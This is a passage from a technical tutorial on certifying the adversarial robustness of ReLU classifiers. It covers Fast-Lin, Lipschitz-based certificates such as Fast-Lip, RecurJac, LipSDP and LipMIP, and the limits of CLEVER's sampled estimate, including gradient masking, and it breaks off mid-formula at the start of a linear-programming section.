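In the two-neuron example at radius 0.4, the true minimum margin is 0.2 and the bound is 0.106. The gap of 0.094 comes entirely from replacing the ReLUs with lines. The margin is smallest at the input $(-0.1,-0.4)$, where $z_1=0$ and $z_2=0.8$. The first neuron adds nothing to the gap because its lower line touches the ReLU at zero. The second neuron's true output is 0.8, but its upper line gives 0.894.

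The derivation by hand avoided this loss by using the fact that the neurons' outputs can differ by at most $2|x_2|$. Fast-Lin cannot use such relations because it relaxes each neuron separately. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, identifies this as a general weakness of methods that treat neurons one by one. These methods account for how neurons in earlier layers combine, but they ignore interactions within a layer because each neuron's interval comes from its own worst-case input. In the example, $z_1$ reaches $-0.3$ at $(-0.4,-0.4)$, while $z_2$ reaches 1.3 at $(0.4,-0.4)$.

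The errors compound with depth. The gap $h=u|l|/(u+|l|)$ grows with both $u$ and $|l|$, and doubles if both double. Loose intervals in one layer therefore produce larger gaps there, which loosen the intervals in the next layer.

Loose intervals can also make stable neurons appear unstable. Suppose we add another hidden layer to the example, with a neuron whose pre-activation is $g$. At radius 0.49 the true minimum of $g$ is 0.02, so this neuron is always on and should need no approximation. But Fast-Lin's interval for it is about $[-0.10,\,2.10]$, so Fast-Lin treats the neuron as unstable and introduces a gap of about 0.098. In Wong and Kolter's terms, loose intervals let the adversary choose activations in later layers that no actual input produces.

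*SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, concludes that methods based on linear relaxation cannot certify any nontrivial robustness for networks with more than 10 layers, because the errors are amplified too much.

How quickly this happens also depends on the weights, which training can change. Wong and Kolter tested two versions of a small network for handwritten digits at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. For the normally trained version, their strongest attack produced errors on 82% of the test images, and the bound certified none of the remaining 18%. For the version trained specifically to do well on the bound, the attack produced errors on 4.1% of the images and the bound failed to certify 5.8%, so the relaxation accounted for at most 1.7 percentage points of the uncertified images.

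## Certifying through the gradient with operator norms and Fast-Lip

Fast-Lin bounds the value of the margin over a ball. Another approach is to bound how fast the margin can change. We can compute the margin at $x_0$ exactly by running the network. If the margin can't fall faster than a certain rate, the input has to move some minimum distance before the margin reaches zero.

### The Lipschitz certificate

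A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin on the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$ if $|g(x)-g(y)|\le L\|x-y\|_p$ for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ in that ball. The smallest such number is the local Lipschitz constant. Taking $x_0$ as one of the two inputs gives

$$g(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\;g(x_0)-L\|\delta\|_p ,$$

which is positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p<g(x_0)/L$. Since the inequality holds only inside the ball, no perturbation smaller than

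$$\min\!\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\,R\right)$$

can change the class.

Any proven upper bound on the local constant $L$ gives a valid certificate, since overestimating $L$ only makes the certificate smaller. Underestimating $L$ can make the certificate false, so sampling gradients, as CLEVER does, gives no guarantee. A small radius $R$ caps the certificate, while a large one usually raises $L$. Bisection can find a good value of $R$, as with Fast-Lin.

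If the margin $g$ is differentiable, its local Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ in the ball, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm from the previous section. A small step $\delta$ changes the margin by about $\nabla g\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\|\nabla g\|_q\|\delta\|_p$ in absolute value.

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so this argument needs a repair. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, replaces the gradient with one-sided directional derivatives, the rates at which the margin starts to change as the input moves in a given direction. For a ReLU network these exist everywhere. The straight path from $x_0$ to $x_0+\delta$ splits into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the margin changes at a constant rate. The margin is continuous even where the rate jumps, so if no piece has a rate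 above $L$, the total change is at most $L\|\delta\|_p$. Bounding the gradient in the regions where it exists is therefore enough.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant layer by layer in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples. A weight matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector by at most its operator norm $\|W\|_p$, the largest ratio of $\|Wv\|_p$ to $\|v\|_p$, and a ReLU never lengthens a difference between two inputs. If $w$ is the row of last-layer weights that gives the margin, then

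$$L\;\le\;\|w\|_q\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\|W^{(k)}\|_p .$$

The operator norm is the largest absolute row sum for $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute column sum for $\ell_1$ and the largest singular value for $\ell_2$. Power iteration, the usual way to compute that singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping too early can make the product of norms too small to be a valid bound.

This bound holds for all inputs, so there is no $R$ to choose, and one computation per pair of classes can be reused for every image. In the two-neuron network, both rows of the first layer have absolute sum 2, as does the margin's row $(1,-1)$, so the product is 4. With a margin of 1 at the origin, the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is 0.25, the same as from interval arithmetic.

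The product is usually far too large for deep networks, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes SeqLip, a refinement that accounts for the misalignment. If the main directions of neighboring layers were random and independent, SeqLip's estimate for wide layers would be smaller than the product by a factor of about $\pi$ per hidden layer, or about 960 for six hidden layers. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so this figure is only a rough indication of how much the product can overestimate, not a certified result.

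The product also includes the weights of neurons that never switch on near $x_0$. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko avoided this by bounding the gradient only within a ball around $x_0$. Their closed-form bound covers networks with one hidden layer and the softplus activation $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Fast-Lip extends the local approach to ReLU networks with any number of layers.

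### How Fast-Lip bounds the gradient

Fast-Lip starts by running Fast-Lin to find out which neurons are always on, always off or unstable in the ball. With one hidden layer, the derivative of the margin with respect to input $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k}=\sum_r w_r\,\lambda_r\,W_{r,k},$$

where $\lambda_r$ is 1 if neuron $r$ is on and 0 if it is off. The always-on neurons contribute a constant, $C_k$. The unstable ones can contribute at most the sum of their positive products $w_rW_{r,k}$, which we call $U_k$, and at least the sum of their negative products, $N_k$. Hence

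$$\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k}\right|\;\le\; v_k=\max\big(|C_k+N_k|,\;|C_k+U_k|\big).$$

Finding the worst on/off pattern for one component of the gradient is easy, because each neuron's product is either positive or negative. The pattern that maximizes the norm of the whole gradient is much harder to find. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) cites a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that, even with one hidden layer, maximizing the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm over these patterns is equivalent to Max-Cut, an NP-complete problem about dividing a graph in two. Fast-Lip avoids the joint problem by bounding each component separately and using $\|v\|_q$ as its bound on $L$.

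In deeper networks, the derivatives passing between layers are ranges rather than fixed numbers. An always-on neuron passes its range through, an always-off neuron replaces it with zero, and an unstable neuron extends it to include zero. In outline:

```text
low = high = w                      # last layer: class c minus class j
for k = m-1 down to 1:
    unstable neurons:  low = min(low, 0);  high = max(high, 0)
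    always-off neurons:  low = high = 0
    P = max(W[k], 0);  N = min(W[k], 0)
    low, high = (low P + high N), (high P + low N)
v = max(|low|, |high|)              # one entry per input
L = q-norm of v
return min(g(x0) / L, R)
```

The main listing by Weng and colleagues instead runs from the input to the output, but they note that starting at the output takes less computation because it needs one row of ranges per rival class rather than one column per pixel. The two directions can give different bounds, and both are valid. Starting at the output, the loop takes little more computation than a few ordinary evaluations of the network, so most of the running time is spent computing the Fast-Lin intervals.

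### The two-neuron network

Up to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25, both neurons are always on, so the gradient is $(0,2)$ and its $\ell_1$ norm is 2. This norm would certify a radius of 0.5, but the bound on $L$ holds only within a ball of radius 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25.

Beyond that radius both neurons are unstable. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, which lies between 0 and 2. The componentwise maxima are $v=(1,2)$, so Fast-Lip's bound on $L$ is 3 and it certifies a radius of 0.333.

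No on/off pattern produces a gradient that large:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Gradient | $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 2) | 2 |
| on | off | (1, 1) | 2 |
| off | on | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first component reaches size 1 only when exactly one neuron is on, and the second reaches 2 only when both are on. The true local constant is 2, which would certify the exact radius of 0.5, so the entire loss comes from maximizing the components separately.

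How much this costs depends on the norm:

| Perturbation norm | Operator norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.445 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.485 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For $\ell_1$ perturbations, the dual norm of the gradient is the size of its largest component, so maximizing the size of each component separately gives the same result as maximizing the norm directly. This probably helps explain why Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lip could beat Fast-Lin in the $\ell_1$ norm on networks with one hidden layer.

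In the $\ell_2$ row, Fast-Lip does worse than the operator norms, even though it uses local information. It also does worse in $\ell_2$ on two of the larger networks in the 2018 benchmark, although the paper states generally that Fast-Lip outperforms the operator-norm bound. Both certificates are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

### Why it weakens with depth

Fast-Lin's intervals loosen from layer to layer, so the neurons in the last few layers are the most likely to be unstable. Weng and colleagues attribute Fast-Lip's overly conservative bounds on deeper networks to these neurons.

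Part of the problem is that Fast-Lip treats all unstable neurons alike. A neuron whose interval barely crosses zero adds almost no slack in Fast-Lin, but in Fast-Lip its slope can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, the bound on $L$ jumps from 2 to 3 when the radius passes 0.25.

Uncertainty from a late layer then grows as it passes back through every earlier weight matrix to the input. At each layer, the procedure above multiplies the width of the ranges, `high - low`, by the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights can no longer cancel. Suppose a layer has 1,024 neurons and the weights connecting them to one input all have the same size and random signs. Their sum is typically about 32 times the size of a single weight, but the sum of their absolute values is 1,024 times that size. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives nontrivial certificates only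 for networks with fewer than four layers.

### Tighter certified constants

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh's RecurJac algorithm recovers some of the lost cancellation. Suppose we know that the margin's derivative with respect to an unstable neuron's output is positive throughout the ball. The sign of a known weight then determines whether switching the neuron on raises or lowers a given component of the gradient, and so whether the worst slope is 0 or 1. RecurJac can then multiply the weights on either side of the neuron together, signs included, and continue with a network that is one layer shallower. For a network with H layers, it takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues report local Lipschitz constants up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from the best earlier non-recursive algorithm.

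LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the $\ell_2$ constant without going through individual components. Take any two inputs, and let $\Delta z_r$ and $\Delta h_r$ be the differences in neuron $r$'s pre-activation and output. Because a ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, $\Delta h_r(\Delta z_r-\Delta h_r)$ is never negative. For one hidden layer, suppose we can find nonnegative multipliers $\mu_r$ such that

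$$L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2-(\Delta g)^2-\sum_r\mu_r\,\Delta h_r(\Delta z_r-\Delta h_r)\;\ge\;0$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, even those that no pair of inputs produces. Then $|\Delta g|\le L\|\Delta x\|_2$, so $L$ is a valid constant. Finding the smallest such $L$ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. In the two-neuron network, $L=2$ and $\mu_1=\mu_2=4$ turn the left side into

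$$2\|\Delta z-\Delta h\|_2^2+(\Delta h_1+\Delta h_2)^2,$$

which is plainly never negative. This certifies the exact $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, where Fast-Lip stops at 0.447.

LipSDP scales poorly because its matrix covers all layers at once, and its Lipschitz constant holds for the whole input space rather than for a ball. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) addresses both problems. It splits the semidefinite program into small subproblems solved layer by layer, so running time grows only linearly with depth. Like Fast-Lip, it uses the ball to narrow the range of slopes each neuron can have. For very small balls, its bounds come close to the norm of the exact gradient at the center. A faster variant uses a closed-form solution at each layer instead of solving semidefinite programs.

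Constants like these often describe the whole vector of scores rather than a margin. Luo and colleagues show that the margin's constant can be larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and 2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Making the margin the network's output, as Fast-Lin does, avoids the need for this factor.

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), computes the Lipschitz constant exactly for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. It represents each neuron's on/off state with an integer variable and requires the states to come from an actual input in the ball. In the example, it would find the true constant, 2. The search can take exponential time, and Luo and colleagues describe it as limited to small networks.

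| Method | Perturbation norm | Where the constant holds | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator norms | any $\ell_p$ | everywhere | computed once per network and pair of classes |
| Fast-Lip | any $\ell_p$ | in a ball | run on networks with over 10,000 neurons, but weak beyond a few layers |
| RecurJac | any $\ell_p$ | in a ball | up to Fast-Lip's cost times the number of layers |
| LipSDP | $\ell_2$ | everywhere | one semidefinite program for the whole network |
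| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | $\ell_2$ | in a ball | linear in the number of layers |
| LipMIP | $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ | in a ball | exact, small networks only |

Luo and colleagues add that exact local constants yield exact certified radii. This happens to be true in the two-neuron network, but it is false in general. Take a network with one input and the margin

$$g(x)=1+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

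starting from $x_0=0$. To the right the margin rises with slope 3, and to the left it falls with slope 1, so the nearest adversarial example is at $x=-1$ and $r_0=1$. The exact local constant is 3 in every ball around zero, which certifies only 0.333. The steep slope counts against the certificate even though moving in that direction makes the prediction safer. Fast-Lin, which bounds the margin itself, certifies 0.4 here.

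## Estimating the bound with CLEVER, and when the estimate fails

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the local Lipschitz constant $L$ from sampled gradients instead of proving an upper bound on it. Because it needs only the network's gradients, it works for almost any architecture and for much larger networks than Fast-Lip can usefully handle.

### From sampled gradients to a score

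For one input and one rival class, Weng and colleagues compute the score as follows.

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$ and compute $\|\nabla g\|_q$ at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its right end-point $\hat a$ as the estimate of $L$.
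5. Return $\min(g(x_0)/\hat a,\,R)$, the formula from the previous section with $\hat a$ in place of $L$.

They use $R=5$ in all their experiments.

It would be simpler to skip the fit and use the largest gradient norm in the whole sample. That number can never exceed $L$, and it will usually fall short, because random points rarely land where the margin is steepest. The fit is meant to make up the difference. It relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the maximum of $n$ independent draws from a distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a non-degenerate limit as $n$ grows, the limit must belong to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. The reverse Weibull family has the cumulative distribution function

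$$G(y)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right]\quad\text{for } y<a,\qquad G(y)=1\quad\text{for } y\ge a,$$

so $a$ is a ceiling that the maxima never exceed. Weng and colleagues choose this family because gradient norms in the ball can't exceed $L$.

To see how much the fit can improve on the largest sampled value, suppose that $L=2$ and that a random point has a gradient norm above $y$ with probability $((2-y)/2)^{10}$. Points with gradient norms near 2 are then very rare, so the maximum of 1,024 draws is typically close to 1, and the maximum of all 512,000 draws is only about 1.5. But the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution with $a=2$, $b=1$ and $c=10$ almost exactly, so a good fit recovers $L=2$ from data that lie mostly around 1. This estimate depends on the tail keeping the same shape above the largest draw, where there are no data.

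### Time per image

On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, one batch took between 2.9 and 8.9 seconds for three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Multiplying by the number of batches gives the time for one image and one target class:

| Network | One batch | 50 batches | 500 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 2.4 min | 24 min |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 4.2 min | 42 min |
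| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 7.4 min | 74 min |

Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500. They suggest starting with a small number and doubling it until the score stops changing. Untargeted scores take far longer to compute when there are many classes. Scoring a single image on ResNet-50 against 999 other classes, with 500 batches each, would take about four weeks if each class were run separately. The paper reports untargeted scores only for data sets with ten classes.

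### The tests on 11 networks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on four networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), four for CIFAR-10 (small color images) and the three ImageNet classifiers. The four networks for each of the smaller data sets were

- an MLP, here a fully connected network with one hidden layer and the softplus activation;
- a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN);
- the same CNN with defensive distillation, a defense that retrains the network on the original network's output probabilities;
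- the same CNN with bounded ReLUs, which stop rising above a fixed cap.

They used 500 test images for each of the smaller data sets and 100 for ImageNet, skipping misclassified ones. Each image had three targets: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up. For comparison, they ran two attacks on the same images and targets: the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Both attacks succeeded every time, so they gave an upper bound on $r_0$ for each image.

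In the $\ell_2$ norm, the CLEVER scores were often close to the distortions found by the CW attack. With random targets, the average score was 0.466 for Inception-v3 (against a CW distortion of 0.595), 0.299 for ResNet-50 (against 0.647) and 0.439 for MobileNet (against 0.603). In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the scores were much lower than the attack distortions. All three networks had an average score of 0.002, while the I-FGSM distortions were 0.010 to 0.012.

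An older sampling method did far worse. It estimates $L$ from the slopes between pairs of random points, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points almost never runs in the steepest direction. For the MNIST CNN with least-likely targets, its $\ell_2$ estimate of the bound was 9.947, although CW found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.377. Sampling gradients avoids this problem because the gradient norm at a point accounts for every direction.

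### Scores above the size of real adversarial examples

A CLEVER score isn't a lower bound on $r_0$ if it is larger than the distortion of an adversarial example for the same image and target. For Inception-v3, this happened in the $\ell_2$ norm on 25% of the images with least-likely targets, 23% with random targets and 15% with runner-up targets. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the share was at most 4%. The true failure rates may be higher, because $r_0$ may be smaller than the distortion that CW found. Weng and colleagues note that the invalid Inception-v3 scores exceeded the CW distortion by a fairly small amount. Inception-v3 had the scores closest to the CW distortions and also the most invalid scores, as one would expect from an estimate with errors in both directions.

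On the smaller data sets, even some averages are too high. This happens in five of the 33 combinations of network and target in the $\ell_2$ norm:

| Network | Target | Average CLEVER score | Average CW distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, MLP | runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
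| CIFAR, MLP | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

For the CIFAR MLP, the score hardly depends on the target class. It falls from 0.620 for the least likely class to 0.599 for the runner-up, while the attack's distortion falls from 1.123 to 0.262.

The bounded-ReLU network for MNIST is a problem even if CLEVER is used only to rank networks, not to estimate a lower bound. Compared with the undefended CNN, its score for least-likely targets rises from 1.257 to 3.312, which suggests that the defense more than doubles robustness. But the CW distortion falls slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349, and the two measures also disagree for the other two targets. This is probably because a bounded ReLU is flat above its cap as well as below zero, so many random points have small gradients even if there is a steep path to another class. This was also the only network tested whose score kept changing noticeably as the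 number of batches grew.

The defenses did not always make the score misleading. For the CIFAR network with bounded ReLUs, both the score and the CW distortion fell, and Weng and colleagues correctly concluded that the defense didn't help there.

### Whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the data and the fitted curve. At the 5% significance level, the maxima passed for 93.3% to 100% of the images, depending on the network, target and norm. All the rates below 98% came from the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs.

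This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test is too lenient. A correctly calibrated test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of samples when the assumption is true, or 25 images out of 500. Here it rejected none in 40 of the 66 combinations. The usual p-values are only right for a curve chosen before seeing the data, but this curve was fitted to the same 500 maxima it was tested against. Even a perfect fit would only describe the range where the maxima lie, and CLEVER needs the end-point beyond that range.

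ReLU networks also pose a more basic problem, because their gradient norms take only finitely many values. The gradient norm is constant wherever the on/off pattern of the neurons is constant, and a ReLU network of any depth has finitely many patterns. For one hidden layer of $U$ neurons and $d$ inputs, Weng and colleagues show in an appendix that the norm takes at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{U}{i}$ different values. If the largest value has a positive probability, a large enough batch almost certainly contains it, and the maximum converges to a single number. The extreme value theorem requires a non-degenerate limit, so it doesn't apply in that case.

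The two-neuron network is the simplest example of this. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around the origin, at least one neuron is on everywhere except at the point $(-0.5,0)$. Wherever a neuron is on, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is 2, as we saw in the previous section. Every random point therefore gives 2, so all 500 maxima equal 2 and there is no distribution to fit. Taking 2 as the estimate gives a score of $\min(1/2,\,0.5)=0.5$, which equals $r_0$. One sample would have given the same score as 512,000, and the score is right only because the gradient norm is at its maximum almost everywhere in the ball.

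A large network may have so many patterns that the gradient norms look continuous. The reverse Weibull curve can then be a reasonable approximation, although the theorem no longer justifies it. Even for continuous distributions, a finite maximum does not guarantee a reverse Weibull limit, because some bounded distributions thin out so quickly near their maximum that the limit is Gumbel instead.

High dimension makes the extrapolation harder still. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in a 784-dimensional $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5, half the volume lies more than 4.99 from the center. The chance that a uniformly random point lies within 2.5 of the image is $2^{-784}$. The CW attack found adversarial examples at average distances of 1.1 to 2.6 for the MNIST networks, so practically none of the sampled gradients come from the region an attack would cross. If the network is steeper near real images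 than far from them, uniform sampling will miss the steeper gradients.

We can measure the resulting error when the exact constant is known. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compared several estimators with their exact solver, LipMIP. They used small networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, with $\ell_\infty$ balls of size 0.1, and other small networks trained on synthetic data.

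| Method | Error in $L$, digits | Error in $L$, synthetic data | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 0 | 69 s |

On the digits, CLEVER recovered only a little of what simple sampling missed. An estimate of $L$ that is 37% too low makes $g(x_0)/L$ about 59% too large. This doesn't always push the score above $r_0$, because the true value of $g(x_0)/L$ is usually below $r_0$, but it isn't guaranteed to be low enough to offset the error. On the synthetic data, the fit overestimated $L$, which makes the score too low and is therefore safe. Fast-Lip's errors are larger, but it never underestimates $L$, and on these networks it was about 10,000 times faster than CLEVER.

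### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the estimate fails completely. Take any network $f$ that is easy to attack and round its inputs first, using the staircase function

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c},$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up to the next whole number. With $c=255$ this only reduces each pixel to 8 bits, so the network $f(h(x))$ classifies images much as before and remains about as easy to attack. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost surely misses them. Every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

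A staircase has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width $\delta$. The function is then continuous with a finite Lipschitz constant, and making $\delta$ smaller brings the chance of sampling a ramp as close to zero as desired. This version is even a ReLU network, since two ReLUs suffice for a ramp of height $s$ that starts at $t$:

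$$\frac{s}{\delta}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t-\delta)\Big].$$

So the Lipschitz argument holds exactly for the counterexample, and only the estimate of $L$ fails.

We can pass both inputs of the two-neuron network through such a staircase, with steps of width 0.1 and ramps that take up one billionth of each step. The network still changes class at $(0,-0.5)$, and $r_0$ is still 0.5. With CLEVER's standard settings, the chance that any of the 512,000 points lands on a ramp is about one in a thousand. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero and the score reaches its cap of $R=5$, ten times the true radius. Doubling the number of batches until the score settles would not reveal the problem, because the score is 5 from the start.

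This is an instance of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples although the examples still exist. Gradient masking also defeats many attacks, and CLEVER was proposed partly so that measuring robustness wouldn't depend on an attack's search succeeding. Goodfellow adds that rounding can produce the same effect by accident, for instance when a sigmoid unit saturates so far that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Goodfellow also points out that CLEVER's score is only an estimate of a bound, not a guaranteed one. CLEVER can't detect gradient masking, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

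### The reply with substitute gradients

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answer that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know what happens to the input. They can therefore work around a staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which other researchers had developed to attack such defenses. The network still rounds its input as usual, but the gradient calculation treats $h$ as the identity function, since $h(x)\approx x$. Each sample is then the gradient of $f$ at the rounded point.

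They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers, using 200 batches and 100 images. One transformation cut each color channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The average $\ell_2$ scores were:

| Target | No transformation | 3-bit color | JPEG | CW distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
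| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

With substitute gradients, the transformed networks no longer appear perfectly robust, and their scores are 19% to 28% lower than the original network's. This resolves the objection for a layer that is known, can be removed and leaves its input nearly unchanged. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that the score may be reasonable if the user knows what masks the gradient and can remove it.

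The reply doesn't restore the lower bound. The Lipschitz argument requires the gradients of the function that classifies the input, and BPDA uses the gradients of a different function. In the two-neuron network, suppose the staircase rounds each input up to a multiple of 0.5, and start from $(0,-0.49)$. The second input rounds to 0, so the margin is 1. The substitute gradients have norm 2, so the score is 0.5. But lowering the second input by 0.01 makes it round to $-0.5$, where the margin is zero, so the score is fifty times the true radius.

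Weng and colleagues also describe Goodfellow's concern as one about black-box attacks, which estimate gradients from small differences in the output. But the staircase argument also applies to exact gradients. If the staircase has ramps instead of jumps, backpropagation returns the exact gradient, which is zero at nearly every point. They also answer that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final softmax by using the scores before it, but this doesn't address saturation in sigmoid units inside the network.

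Masking is harder to deal with when nobody designed it, because a designer who knows every layer may still not know that the gradients are misleading. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. The network classified 88.5% of test images correctly under that attack and none under an iterated attack with the same limit on the perturbation. Such a network has no staircase to remove, so BPDA has nothing to replace. This doesn't prove that CLEVER would overestimate the network's robustness. Gomes expects the gradients of such networks to be unusually large near the data, which would lower the score if the samples included them.

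### Second-order CLEVER

The same reply introduced a version of the score that also uses curvature. For a network with smooth activations, let $\gamma$ be the margin at $x_0$, let $b$ be the norm of its gradient there, and let $a$ be the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

$$g(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\;\gamma-b\|\delta\|-\tfrac12a\|\delta\|^2,$$

which is positive as long as

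$$\|\delta\|<\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

As before, the result is at most $R$. The values of $\gamma$ and $b$ are exact, and only $a$ has to be estimated, by sampling and an extreme-value fit. The method was tested only for the $\ell_2$ norm.

On a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh activations, neither version was consistently better. The second-order score was larger for 82% of the images with runner-up targets, but only for 46% with least-likely targets and 24% with random ones. Its average for random targets was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the ordinary score and 0.264 for the CW attack.

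The formula doesn't work for ReLU networks. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so sampling would give $a=0$ and the bound would reduce to $\gamma/b$, as if no neuron ever switched between active and inactive.

### How researchers describe and use CLEVER now

The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues describes CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice, but without a formal certificate. *LipBaB* (2021), which introduced another exact method for Lipschitz constants, also lists it as a heuristic. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) is more generous, placing CLEVER among approaches with statistical guarantees, which it defines as quantitative bounds on the error. CLEVER as published returns a single number with no error bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) mentions it as an example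 of work on tighter upper bounds for the local Lipschitz constant, although the estimate can lie below the true value.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library with functions for computing the targeted and untargeted versions of the CLEVER score. Users should check whether the result equals $R$, because a score of $R$ is only the value the user set. The cause may be a ball that is too small or gradients that have vanished.

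*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses CLEVER to support a new robustness measure, showing that both rank a set of CIFAR-10 models in the same order. This agreement is evidence for the new measure only to the extent that CLEVER's ranking is reliable, and the bounded-ReLU network for MNIST gives reason to doubt that it is.

A study can report a CLEVER score without using the method. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVER among its certified robustness metrics and reports scores below 1.5 for some types of network attack and above 8 for others. But its formula is the average $\ell_2$ distance between 100 samples of the same class. The formula doesn't include a gradient, a margin or a classifier, so it can't distinguish between the three models the study compares.

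## What solving the linear program adds

Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and fixes the lower line in advance. A linear program (LP) can instead use every linear constraint that holds for a single ReLU and find the smallest margin they jointly allow. Solving the LP takes much longer, and the resulting bound is often only modestly tighter than Fast-Lin's.

### The triangle and the program

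Let $h$ be the output of an unstable neuron with pre-activation $z$ between $l$ and $u$. Then

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l).$$

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU, so no other valid linear constraint on $z$ and $h$ alone can shrink it. Its area is $u|l|/2$, half the area between Fast-Lin's two lines.

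For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the whole program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & w\cdot h^{(m-1)}+b\\
\text{subject to}\quad & h^{(0)}=x,\qquad -\epsilon\le x_i-x_{0,i}\le\epsilon,\\
& z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\\
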